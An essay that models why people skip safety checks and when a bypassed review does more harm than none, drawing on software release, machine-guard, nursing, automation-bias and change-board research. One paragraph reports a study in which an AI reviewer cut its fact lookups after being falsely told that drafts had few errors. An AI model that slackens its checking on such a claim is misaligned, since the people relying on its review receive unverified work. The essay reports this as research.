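# Why expensive safety gates get bypassed, and when a trusted gate is worse than none

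## What a gate costs and when skipping it pays

A safety gate is a check that a change, an action or a release must pass before it goes ahead. Banks require a second signature on large payments. Factories fit presses with guards that stop the machine when somebody opens them, and software companies test a programmer's work and have a colleague review it before customers receive it. Gates have also become common in artificial intelligence. A coding assistant may ask its user's permission before it runs a command, and a laboratory tests a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Every gate takes time, usually from people who are trying to get other work done, and people often find a way round it. This is partly carelessness, but skipping a check can also make sense for the person doing it, and we can work out when with a little arithmetic.

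### A software release and its gates

In an ordinary software release, a developer writes a change to a program, and automated tests run on it as the first gate. The developer then opens a pull request to ask a colleague to review the change before it joins the shared code. This review is the second gate. If the colleague approves, the company releases the new version to its customers.

A bypass is any way in which work goes ahead without the check having happened in substance. It takes four forms:

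- Skipping: the developer merges the change without a review, or switches off the test that fails.
- Using an exception route, an official faster path with fewer checks. Companies keep one for emergencies, and a developer in a hurry can call an ordinary change an emergency.
- Setting a blanket permission, so that the gate no longer stops a whole class of items. A team might let every change to a settings file through unread.
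- Approving without looking. When a reviewer does this by habit, it is reflexive approval.

Reflexive approval is the hardest of these to notice, since the log shows the same approval that a careful reading would have left.

A gate's detection rate is the share of bad items it stops when someone applies it, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. If reviewers who read the code catch 80 of every 100 faulty changes, the detection rate is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. A false alarm is a good item that the gate stops or flags, such as a sound change that fails a badly written test. The bypass rate is the share of items that pass the gate without a real check. It is independent of the detection rate, so a company can have excellent reviewers and still release most of its changes unread. Releasing unread changes does more damage if other people rely on the review.

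A gate takes up people's time in several ways. Someone has to read the code or look through the test results. Waiting often takes longer, because a ten-minute review may start a day after the request, and the developer can't safely build on the change until it is reviewed. Meanwhile the developer turns to other work, then has to drop it and recall the old problem when the reviewer asks questions. False alarms can be the worst part, because somebody has to investigate, establish that nothing is wrong and then get the change approved. These burdens are immediate, while the benefit is that some harm doesn't happen, often to somebody else.

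### The skipping rule

A person gains by skipping a check when

c + f·w > p·d·L

On the left, c is the time one check takes, counting waiting and interruption as lost working time. The false-alarm rate f is the share of checks that end in a false alarm, and w is the time each false alarm takes to clear. On the right, p is the chance that the item is bad, d is the detection rate, and L is the loss that falls on that person if a bad item gets through. The formula includes the detection rate because a check prevents the loss only if it detects the fault.

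Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, 5% of checks raise a false alarm, and a false alarm takes 60 minutes to clear. The check takes 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 13 minutes on average. Suppose also that one change in 1,000 is bad and that the check catches 80% of bad changes. If the developer spends 20 hours on repairs and explanations after a bad release, the check saves the developer an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 1,200 minutes, or about 1 minute. The company as a whole might lose 2,000 hours to the same release, counting support staff, customers and other teams, so the check would save the company an average of 96 minutes.

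So each check saves the company a net 83 minutes but takes a net 12 minutes from the developer. This gate can fail even if nobody is lazy or mistaken. The developer's own loss from a bad release would have to reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, before doing the check saved them time.

Changing the inputs one or two at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Cost of one check | Saved for the developer | Saved for the company |
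|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 min | 1 min | 96 min |
| One change in 10,000 is bad | 13 min | 0.1 min | 9.6 min |
| One change in 100 is bad | 13 min | 9.6 min | 960 min |
| 20% of checks raise a false alarm | 22 min | 1 min | 96 min |
| Check takes 1 minute, 1% false alarms | 1.6 min | 1 min | 96 min |
| 1-in-50 chance of a 20-hour penalty for skipping | 13 min | 25 min | 96 min |

When bad changes are rare enough, the check is no longer worthwhile even for the company. In the example, this happens when about one change in 7,400 is bad. Careful developers can bring p down that far, and so can an earlier gate such as tests, since the reviewer sees only the changes that pass them. Developers also have some idea of how likely each change is to be bad. Skipping review of a spelling correction may cost the company nothing on average, if the developer is right about which changes are harmless.

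False alarms add to the left-hand side, and when faults are rare, they far outnumber real catches. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer in the example sees about 62 false alarms for every bad change the check stops. Self-interest alone would not lead the developer to run even a one-minute check with 1% false alarms, because it burdens them slightly more than it benefits them.

A penalty for skipping adds the chance that somebody notices, multiplied by the size of the penalty, to the right-hand side. If the company audits one change in 50 and the developer minds the penalty as much as losing 20 hours, that adds 24 minutes, and skipping no longer pays. Punishing developers for faults that reach customers is much less effective because such faults are rare. To close the 12-minute gap that way, the company would have to raise the developer's own loss by about 250 hours per fault.

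*ZETAR* (2022), which formally models how employees decide whether to follow security rules, similarly finds that a higher penalty makes them comply at a lower level of suspected risk. Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of the research, traces the claim that stated penalties improve security behaviour to a 1990 paper by Straub, and reports that other studies have challenged it. One possible reason is that a penalty can only apply to a bypass that somebody can see. Approving in five seconds without reading doesn't leave a gap in the log the way a missing review does. A strict penalty for skipping may therefore push people to approve without reading, which would improve the company's compliance figures without helping its reviewers catch more faults.

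### Why computer users ignore security advice

The best-known version of this arithmetic concerns ordinary computer users, who choose weak passwords and click through warnings despite decades of instruction. Herley (2009), a Microsoft researcher, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that they are right to do so. He proposed that advice does more harm than good unless the burden it puts on the user is smaller than Δp·H, where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Δp·H has the same form as the right-hand side of the skipping rule, because a gate that catches a share d of bad items cuts the chance of harm by p·d.

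Following the advice can take users more time than the attacks it prevents. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. Following advice against it must take each user less than a second a day, or users as a group will spend more time on the precaution than on the attack. Herley estimated that phishing, in which criminals set up fake websites to collect passwords, caught 0.37% of users a year. At 10 hours per victim, that is 2.22 minutes per user per year. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, so even if it stopped phishing completely, it would take 164 times as much of their time as phishing does.

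Direct financial losses hardly changed the result, since banks absorbed most of them. American rules capped a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. The user's L in the skipping rule was therefore mainly wasted hours, with almost no money lost.

Herley's sharpest example is the browser warning about a faulty certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity. As far as he could determine, every such warning users saw was a false alarm. The warnings came from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates, while phishing sites mostly had no certificates and so triggered no warning. He knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm. These observations date from 2009, but whenever a gate stops catching real threats, all the effort it demands is spent on false alarms.

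Herley's argument has weaknesses. He conceded that nobody knew how many accounts were compromised because of weak passwords, so he could not calculate the benefit of much of the advice. He also treated users' refusal as evidence that the cost exceeds the benefit, which is circular if the question is whether users weigh costs and benefits. And his calculations count the victim's time and money but leave out the harm a hijacked computer does to other people. Herley wrote that much of the advice is beneficial and that users should not read the paper as encouragement to ignore it.

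Users who ignore phishing advice and developers who skip the release check both act rationally, but only the phishing advice deserved to be ignored. Users as a whole would lose by following it, so it makes sense to withdraw it or make it far less work to follow. The company in the release example gains from its check and loses when developers skip it.

### The compliance budget

The skipping rule treats each check as if the developer had faced no others that day. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits that employees experienced or expected for themselves, and those they perceived for the organisation. From this the researchers developed the idea of a compliance budget, which holds that employees will put up with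 only so much and that managers should plan their demands as they would plan spending. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how large the budget is or how fast it runs down, but the idea fits Herley's argument that once it is used up, a user can take on a further piece of advice only by abandoning another.

For a developer who submits five changes a day, the 13-minute check takes 65 minutes. If a manager adds a two-minute check to that day, people may do it but stop doing something else. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the same research, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one and that it builds up over tasks. The value of c that matters is therefore the burden the developer feels at the end of a long afternoon, which is usually greater than the measured time suggests.

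People who run out of patience with a protection sometimes replace it with their own. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* describes "shadow security", a term from work by Kirlappos and colleagues for the substitutes that employees devise when they believe they cannot follow the official policy. A developer who cannot wait for a formal review might ask a colleague to glance at the code. Security staff usually cannot see this informal check, so nobody finds out whether it is safer or less safe than the official one.

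### Scoring the incentive to defeat a machine guard

Factory safety has gone further than software in treating the incentive to bypass safeguards as something to measure before an accident. The international standard ISO 14119 covers interlocking devices, which keep a machine from running while its guard is open. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause on designing machines to minimise the motivation to defeat these devices, and an annex on that motivation.

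The scoring method came from the research institute of the DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's web application *MaSeM* applies it. An assessor who knows the machine lists its operating modes and protective devices, then every task that workers carry out inside the protected area. For each task, the assessor enters what a worker would gain by defeating the guard, such as higher output or a better view of the process. *Stop manipulation*, a poster by the safety-equipment maker Pilz, includes a table based on the standard that rates the benefit as none, minor or substantial.

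According to DGUV's *A new app* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the tool, even the smallest benefit counts as a sign of an incentive. The assessor must also establish whether the operating mode permits the task and whether a worker can do it with the guard working. If the answer to either is no, the machine is unsafe whatever the scores. For example, if a machine will not move with its guard open, a worker who has to clear a jam has no compliant way to watch the part that jams. The remedy is often another operating mode. ISO (2007), in an amendment to an earlier edition, noted that alternative modes can remove the temptation to defeat a guard.

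The assessor essentially scores the left-hand side of the skipping rule and does not subtract the worker's risk of injury from the benefit. This seems a sensible choice for a designer, because a worker who repeatedly clears jams feels the delay every time but in most cases is never injured.

Survey estimates suggest that workers often act on the incentive to bypass a gate. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that workers defeat the guards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Asked which tasks most often lead to this, 63.3% named troubleshooting and clearing faults, and about half named setting up or repairing the machine. While 45.4% said that workers defeat movable guards frequently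 or permanently, only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. DGUV described these devices as less of a hindrance to work, so the difference is what we would expect if c drives behaviour.

Managers also contribute to the incentive. Of the respondents, 50.7% knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated guard. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated guards where superiors tolerated the practice, and 22.9% where superiors did not. These estimates come from people who chose to answer and were recruited partly through trade fairs and social media, and the link with tolerance is a correlation.

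Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. DGUV reported the result as at least 37% of stationary machines, while other DGUV documents give it as about a third of protective devices. The apparent fall since then may be real, and 57.3% of the later respondents believed bypassing had declined over ten years, but the two surveys measured it differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

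### Habit, deadlines and ignorance

Machine guards also raise a difficulty for the rule. The loss from a crushed hand falls on the worker, so L is very large, and people defeat guards all the same. Few of them can be working out p·d·L at the machine. DGUV names underestimated risks and ignorance of hazards as a major factor in unsafe behaviour, and DGUV's *New web portal* (2011) gives time pressure as a frequent motive. In office work, *The impact of an employee's psychological contract breach on compliance* (2023) disputes the usual excuse. Most employees say that they lack the time to follow every security policy, but the authors attribute non-compliance to psychological motives. Employees who felt that their employer had broken its side of the bargain had lower intentions to comply. (The study measured intentions, which are some distance from behaviour.)

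The objection is right about how people think, but the rule can still describe which gates they bypass and when. Deadline pressure fits the rule most easily, because it makes each minute more valuable without changing the expected loss. On the eve of a release, the 13-minute check may matter as much as a 39-minute one would on a quiet day. Bypasses should then cluster just before deadlines and at the slowest gates.

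People who don't know the risks act on the values of p and L they believe, rather than the true ones. Teaching them the real risks will help where the real numbers favour the check, as they may well do for a worker with a hand in a press. It will do little to change the decision of the developer in the release example, who would still gain by skipping even if they knew every figure exactly.

To account for resentment, the formula needs a term for how much people care about their employer's losses. Most people care somewhat, and in the release example a little is enough. A developer who gives the company's other losses about 13% of the weight of their own will do the check. An employee who feels cheated may give those losses no weight. This would explain why many people comply with gates even when skipping them would be better for them personally, and why goodwill helps whoever runs the gate.

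A person acting from habit isn't weighing the quantities in the rule, but those quantities still determine the experience that forms the habit. At five changes a day over 200 working days, the developer does 1,000 checks a year, and about 50 of them end in false alarms. The expected number of real catches is 0.8, and there is a 45% chance that the year passes without any. Herley cites a study by Sunshine and colleagues in which repeated warnings without a real threat had in effect trained users to ignore them.

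The rule can explain any bypass if we choose the value of a minute, the believed risk and the weight on the employer's losses after the event. It is testable only if someone measures c, f and w beforehand and predicts which gates people will bypass, as the ISO 14119 method attempts to do for machines.

Developers who skip a check out of habit also respond more slowly to changed conditions than those who weigh the time it takes against the time it saves. If the share of bad changes rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the check would save the developer about 19 minutes, and a calculating developer who knew this would start doing it again. One who had skipped it for a year out of habit would probably keep skipping it until something broke. Habit also delays the response when a check improves, so a team that fixes a test notorious for false alarms should expect developers to keep ignoring it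 for a while.

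## When a bypassed check is worse than no check

How carefully people handle an item before and after a gate depends partly on what they think the gate catches. If they rely on a check that hardly anyone carries out, more bad items can get through than if everyone had known there was no check.

### The argument from unearned trust

Take a company whose rules say that a colleague must review every software change. The argument runs as follows:

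1. Everyone at the company knows about the review.
2. Knowing about it, they take less care themselves. Developers test their changes less before submitting them, the testers who try out the finished version hurry, and the manager who signs off the release asks fewer questions.
3. Reviewers approve most changes without reading them, or read them and miss the faults.
4. The extra faults that everyone else now lets through outnumber the faults that the review stops, so customers receive more of them than they would have without a review.

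The testers here have unearned trust in the review, meaning they rely on it more than its tested detection rate and actual use justify. Relying on it would be sensible if reviewers read everything, because the testers could then spend their time on something else. But testers usually know only what the rule requires, not whether anyone follows it.

### The condition for net harm

Let m0 be the share of bad items that later care catches when there is no gate, and m1 the share it catches when people rely on one. A gate with detection rate d and bypass rate b really stops a share d(1 − b) of bad items. The rest get through if later care misses them too, so the gate does net harm when

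(1 − d(1 − b))(1 − m1) > 1 − m0

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the faulty changes they read but approve 80% of changes unread. The review stops 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of faulty changes. Suppose also that testers would catch 70% of the faulty changes they test if they knew there was no review, but catch only 50% when they rely on it. With the review, 0.82 × 0.5 = 41% of faulty changes reach customers, compared with 30% without it.

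To break even, the gate must stop a share (m0 − m1)/(1 − m1) of bad items, which is 40% in this example. Reviewers catch 90% of the faulty changes they read, so they must read at least 44% of all faulty changes, which means the bypass rate must stay below about 56%.

| Bypass rate | Faulty changes the review really stops | Reach customers if testers' catch rate falls to 50% | Reach customers if it stays at 70% |
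|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 72% | 14% | 8% |
| 40% | 54% | 23% | 14% |
| 56% | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| 80% | 18% | 41% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 30% |

In the last column, the review never lets through more than the 30% that would get through without it. This holds for any choice of numbers, because if everyone else works as carefully as before, a gate can't increase the number of bad items that get through, however many it misses. It still takes up reviewers' time and delays releases, so it may waste money, but it doesn't make customers less safe. The argument from unearned trust therefore depends on people becoming less careful.

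The less a gate actually stops, the less complacent testers have to become before it does net harm. At an 80% bypass rate, a drop in the testers' catch rate from 70% to below about 63% is enough. If reviewers read every change, only 10% of faulty changes would get past them, so the review could not do net harm even if the testers caught nothing.

The same condition applies to a gate that nobody bypasses but that misses most faults, because the condition depends only on the product d(1 − b). People may have even less reason to suspect such a gate. In July 2024, for example, a validator at the security company CrowdStrike passed a faulty update.

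The formula doesn't account for developers creating more faults because they expect a review, which would make a bypassed review worse. If they produced 10% more faulty changes, the highest tolerable bypass rate in the example would fall from 56% to just under 50%. The formula also assumes that testers are as likely to catch a fault that reviewers missed as any other fault. A fault that is hard for a reviewer to see is probably hard for a tester too, so a review may mostly stop faults that the testers would have caught anyway.

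### Watching the gauges with an automated aid

The clearest test of whether people become less careful when a computer helps them is a flight simulator experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

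The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups had the same gauges, so the difference comes from having the aid. Missing a problem because the automation did not flag it is an error of omission. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the instruments showed that the instructions were wrong. Researchers call this an error of commission, and they call the tendency behind both errors "automation bias".

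In the net-harm condition, m0 was 97% and m1 was 59%. If students responded to everything the aid announced, it had to announce about 93% of events to break even on missed events. It announced 94%. The aid did better on a broader measure, with students who had it responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. Skitka's results support the premise that people take less care when they have an aid, but also show that a good enough aid more than makes up for this.

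The students underrated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, well below the true figure, yet they watched the gauges less closely than students who had no aid. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map missed more events (correlation 0.44). People may relax because they feel that watching is no longer their job, even if they know that the aid is unreliable.

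In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not significantly change either kind of error, though that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each one helped. Students taught specifically about automation bias followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

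Students working for course credit have little at stake, but professional pilots also made errors of commission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not sufficient evidence of one. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and reports that simple practice does not overcome it. It arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for anyone testing software before a deadline.

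### Reliance on AI

Work on AI has produced similar results. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside 40 suggestions from an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

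The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, as the skipping rule would predict. People with a more favourable attitude towards AI were also less likely to correct wrong suggestions.

AI systems that review other AI systems' work can also check less when they are falsely told that the earlier work is good. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI-written drafts of financial briefs and could look up the true figures one line at a time. The true error rate was 30%. When the experimenters told the reviewer that it was 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average across 40 paired drafts. The model was following the arithmetic in its prompt, and the paper concedes that the test is not direct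 evidence about people. The test does isolate the effect of the false statement, which was enough to reduce checking.

The evidence on people is more mixed than these examples suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers with no stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task resembling their real work found much weaker evidence of bias or none. So the laboratory figures probably overstate how much a conscientious professional relaxes. This is less reassuring when the people who check after the gate have little to lose from a fault, like the developer in the release example.

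### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Another researcher, who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked, compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

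The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed one for 93.5% of them. But only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Nearly all the others were what the researchers call "primed": the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the expected dose before the second nurse had worked it out. A manager who looked only at whether a second nurse had taken part would see an almost perfect record.

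Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checks required by the hospital and fewer errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses who choose to check may do it more seriously, but they may also be more careful in general, and an observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations.

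These results make the double-check look expensive and close to useless, but they don't show that it did harm. Showing that would have required comparable wards where nurses knew that nobody would check their work. The results do show that a little complacency could be enough for net harm. If every primed check counted as a bypass, the bypass rate would be 99%, and with the other numbers from the software example, the check would do net harm if later care fell from 70% to 69.7%. Primed checks presumably catch some errors, so care would have to fall further than that.

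Other research on nurses offers some support for this but does not settle the matter. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and noted that double-checking may shift responsibility from one nurse to the other, so that each pays less attention. They also concluded that there was insufficient evidence that it reduces errors. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital simulation in which participants carried out a median of one of the seven parts of a double-check. However, *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with a single check. The researchers who found this 29% reduction doubted that it mattered clinically, because the absolute difference was so small. If the figures are right, double-checking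 on those wards prevented more errors than any loss of care caused.

### When more guards mean less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument about nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan warned that extra guards could reduce security, and gave three reasons. One failure can defeat several guards at once, as when one of them is working for the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work. Managers who feel well protected may also take risks they would otherwise avoid, which Sagan called overcompensation.

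Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, set out the numbers in Sagan's model of shirking. A lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two have an 84% chance of stopping the attack and four have a 76% chance. Five have a 56% chance, which is lower than that of one guard alone, and six have no chance.

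Bunn objected that this result comes from the choice to subtract. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the team's chance rises to about 92% at five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, adding guards brings the chance close to 100%. Bunn also described ways a larger team could improve security. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while a larger team might stand its ground, and a facility with more guards can require that nobody do a critical job alone. No public data showed how strong these effects were, so he proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already staged.

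Later work has not measured the size of the effect in real guards, which is what Bunn wanted to know. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions about guards. Sagan's argument is best read as a reason to test a layered system as a whole, since testing each guard alone would miss any effect the guards have on one another.

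### Seat belts and partial compensation

Sagan's overcompensation is an example of risk compensation, the idea that people who feel safer behave more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman made it famous in 1975 by arguing that drivers who wear seat belts drive less carefully. Researchers can test this by counting deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driver's seat belt doesn't directly protect. If belts make drivers less careful, these deaths should rise as more drivers wear them.

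Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested the idea with data from all American states from 1983 to 1997. Seat belts reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them. Some earlier studies had found evidence of compensation, but Cohen and Einav thought a few of these had confused cause and effect, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous.

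In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the data to 2019 and found 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Most of their estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three out of four estimates linked a switch from a weaker law to a stronger one with more deaths outside cars. So drivers may compensate somewhat, but not enough to cancel the benefit to people in cars.

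This is good evidence against the view that people always use up a safety improvement by taking more risks. It is weaker evidence against the argument from unearned trust, because seat belts work. Cohen and Einav cite laboratory evidence that belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. Carelessness would cancel that benefit only if belted drivers had 67% to 100% more such accidents. In the software example with an 80% bypass rate, testers would cancel the gate's benefit by missing only 22% more faults than before. Partial compensation is enough to do net harm when the gate stops very little.

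Drivers also know whether they are wearing a belt, so a driver who leaves it off can slow down. A tester can't tell whether the reviewer read a change before approving it.

### Bypasses that other people can see

When a bypass is visible, the people who handle the item later can recognise it and take the same care they would have taken without a gate. A hidden bypass leaves the item looking as if it had passed a real check.

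In the software example, suppose every unread change carried a note saying that nobody had reviewed it, and testers gave those changes their full attention. They would catch 70% of the faults in unread changes and 50% of the faults in the rest. The share of faulty changes that reached customers would be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 25%, compared with 41% when the bypasses are hidden and 30% with no review. Review would then be better than no review, even though reviewers skipped as many changes as before. If only some of the unread changes carried the note, about 69% of them would need it for review to do as well as no review.

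Skipping a review or using an exception route usually leaves a record that later testers can see. A blanket permission appears in the settings, where they may never look. They can't see that an approval was reflexive, or that a nurse doing a double-check had been primed to expect a particular answer.

Penalizing people for skipping a gate can therefore make it more dangerous if they instead start approving changes without reviewing them. In the example, the bypass rate would stay at 80%, but the share of faulty changes that reach customers would rise from 25% to 41% because the bypasses would be hidden.

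General warnings are a poor substitute for marking the specific items affected. Skitka's students knew that their aid was unreliable, and even underestimated its reliability, but they did not know which events it had missed. Similarly, if a company tells its testers that reviewers skip most changes, the testers still don't know which ones. To be safe, they would have to treat every change as unreviewed, and few would keep that up for long.

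Marking each item works only if the testers have time to act on the notes, and if four changes in five carry one, they may soon stop noticing them. The 25% figure is therefore the company's best case.

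## Boards that approve software changes

Many large companies add another gate after code review, a change advisory board that must approve a change before it goes into the systems customers use. The board is made up of managers and senior engineers, most from outside the team that wrote the change. *Ringing Down The Curtain On Change Management Theater*, a blog post from the technology research firm Forrester, compares the board's weekly or biweekly meeting to a medieval court where peasants ask for favours.

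Companies keep these boards partly because regulators and auditors expect a control like this. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, calls separation of duties a common regulatory requirement. The rule is that nobody should control a change from start to finish, so a bank's programmer can't alter the payment system without somebody else knowing. The board's approvals also give compliance staff the evidence they need that somebody authorised each change. A board can help with coordination too, for example by stopping two teams from altering connected systems on the same night.

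### From request to release

The details vary between companies, but a change typically goes through these steps:

1. The developer writes a change request. GitLab's *Change Management Policy* asks for the reason for the change, its impact, the testing procedure and a way to undo the change if it fails.
2. The developer assesses the risk. At VCU Technology Services, a university computing department, software then assigns the change a level based on that assessment.
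3. The level helps to determine who must approve. Routine, low-risk changes usually have approval in advance, while the riskiest go to the board.
4. The board considers what would happen if the change failed, whether the date is suitable and whether the team could recover. It then approves the change, rejects it or asks for more work.
5. The team makes the change and checks that everything still works.

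Emergency changes, such as the repair of a failed system, take an exception route.

If a board meets every two weeks, a finished change waits a week on average before anyone discusses it. Approval can also require a lot of paperwork. In Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, Gus Paul of the bank Morgan Stanley describes an engineer who needed 81 steps to create the paperwork and get approval for one line of code. A co-author of the article runs a company that sells tools for tracking software changes, so this may be an extreme example.

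### A million changes at British financial firms

The best figures on what boards do come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. It analysed over 1 million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, and its main figures come from 23 firms. An incident here mostly means an unplanned interruption to a computer service or a drop in its quality.

| Type of change | Usual route | Number in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
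|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Management and board approval | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Faster approval, fewer checks | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |
| All changes | Varies with risk | Over 1 million | 1.6% |

Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some did not reject a single one all year. The FCA questioned how much assurance such boards provide, and suggested that many work more like flight controllers. The boards' workload may partly explain this. The firms averaged nearly 3,000 major changes each that year, or more than 50 a week, so a board that met for two hours a week would have about two minutes for each change.

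A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board approves changes without reviewing them. If 5% of proposals were bad and the board caught every one, it would still approve the other 95%. Developers who expect hard questions may also fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, so the board may prevent failures without rejecting anything.

The figures do limit how much a board can stop by rejecting proposals. Suppose a board considers 1,000 major changes and approves 900, of which 3.8%, or about 34, cause incidents. If all 100 rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the board stopped 100 of 134 bad changes, a detection rate of about 75%. If it rejected changes at random, only about four of the 100 would have been bad, and the detection rate was 10%. A board that approves every change stops none by rejection. To find out where its own board falls in this wide range, a company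 could submit proposals with seeded faults (errors planted on purpose) and count how many the board catches.

Firms send changes to boards when the changes look risky, so the high incident rate of major changes doesn't show that boards fail. People from the industry told the FCA that major changes fail more often because they are complex and hard to split into smaller parts. Without a board, the rate might have been 3.8% or 8%.

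Emergency changes skip some of the checks yet caused slightly fewer incidents than other changes, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the checks. The FCA pointed out that staff may already have an incident open for the problem they are repairing, so a failed repair may not count as a new one. People may also be more careful in an emergency.

Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of the total, but almost 20% at some firms. Developers at slow-moving firms could have produced this difference by relabelling ordinary changes as emergencies to avoid the wait. But the firms at 20% may just have had more real emergencies, since the FCA found that firms with less outdated technology made fewer emergency changes and that more of those changes succeeded.

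One of the FCA's findings counts in favour of formal approval. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Governance covers much more than boards, though, and a firm may have new arrangements because something recently went wrong. Still, the review as a whole gives little support for abolishing oversight.

### Slow approval and large releases

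DORA relies mainly on surveys that ask software professionals how their teams work and how well their releases go. It then looks for practices associated with good results. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of data from over 31,000 professionals. According to Team Topologies, organisations that required formal approval from an outside body, such as a board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Low performers release slowly and rarely, have more failures and take long to recover from them. DORA found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

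DORA explains this as a feedback loop. When approval is slow, teams release less often and put more into each release. Larger releases are riskier and do more damage when they fail. Managers respond to the failures by adding approvals, which makes releases even slower and larger. DORA reports that its data supported the link from heavy approval to larger releases and more failures.

Some of that link is simple arithmetic. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault. If a team releases every change separately, 1% of its releases fail. If it bundles 50 changes into each release, about 40% of its releases fail, although it has produced no more faults. Bundling adds harm after a failure, because the team has to work out which of the 50 changes caused it, and if the team withdraws the release, customers lose the good changes along with the bad one. The changes may also clash, and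 50 changes make 1,225 possible pairs.

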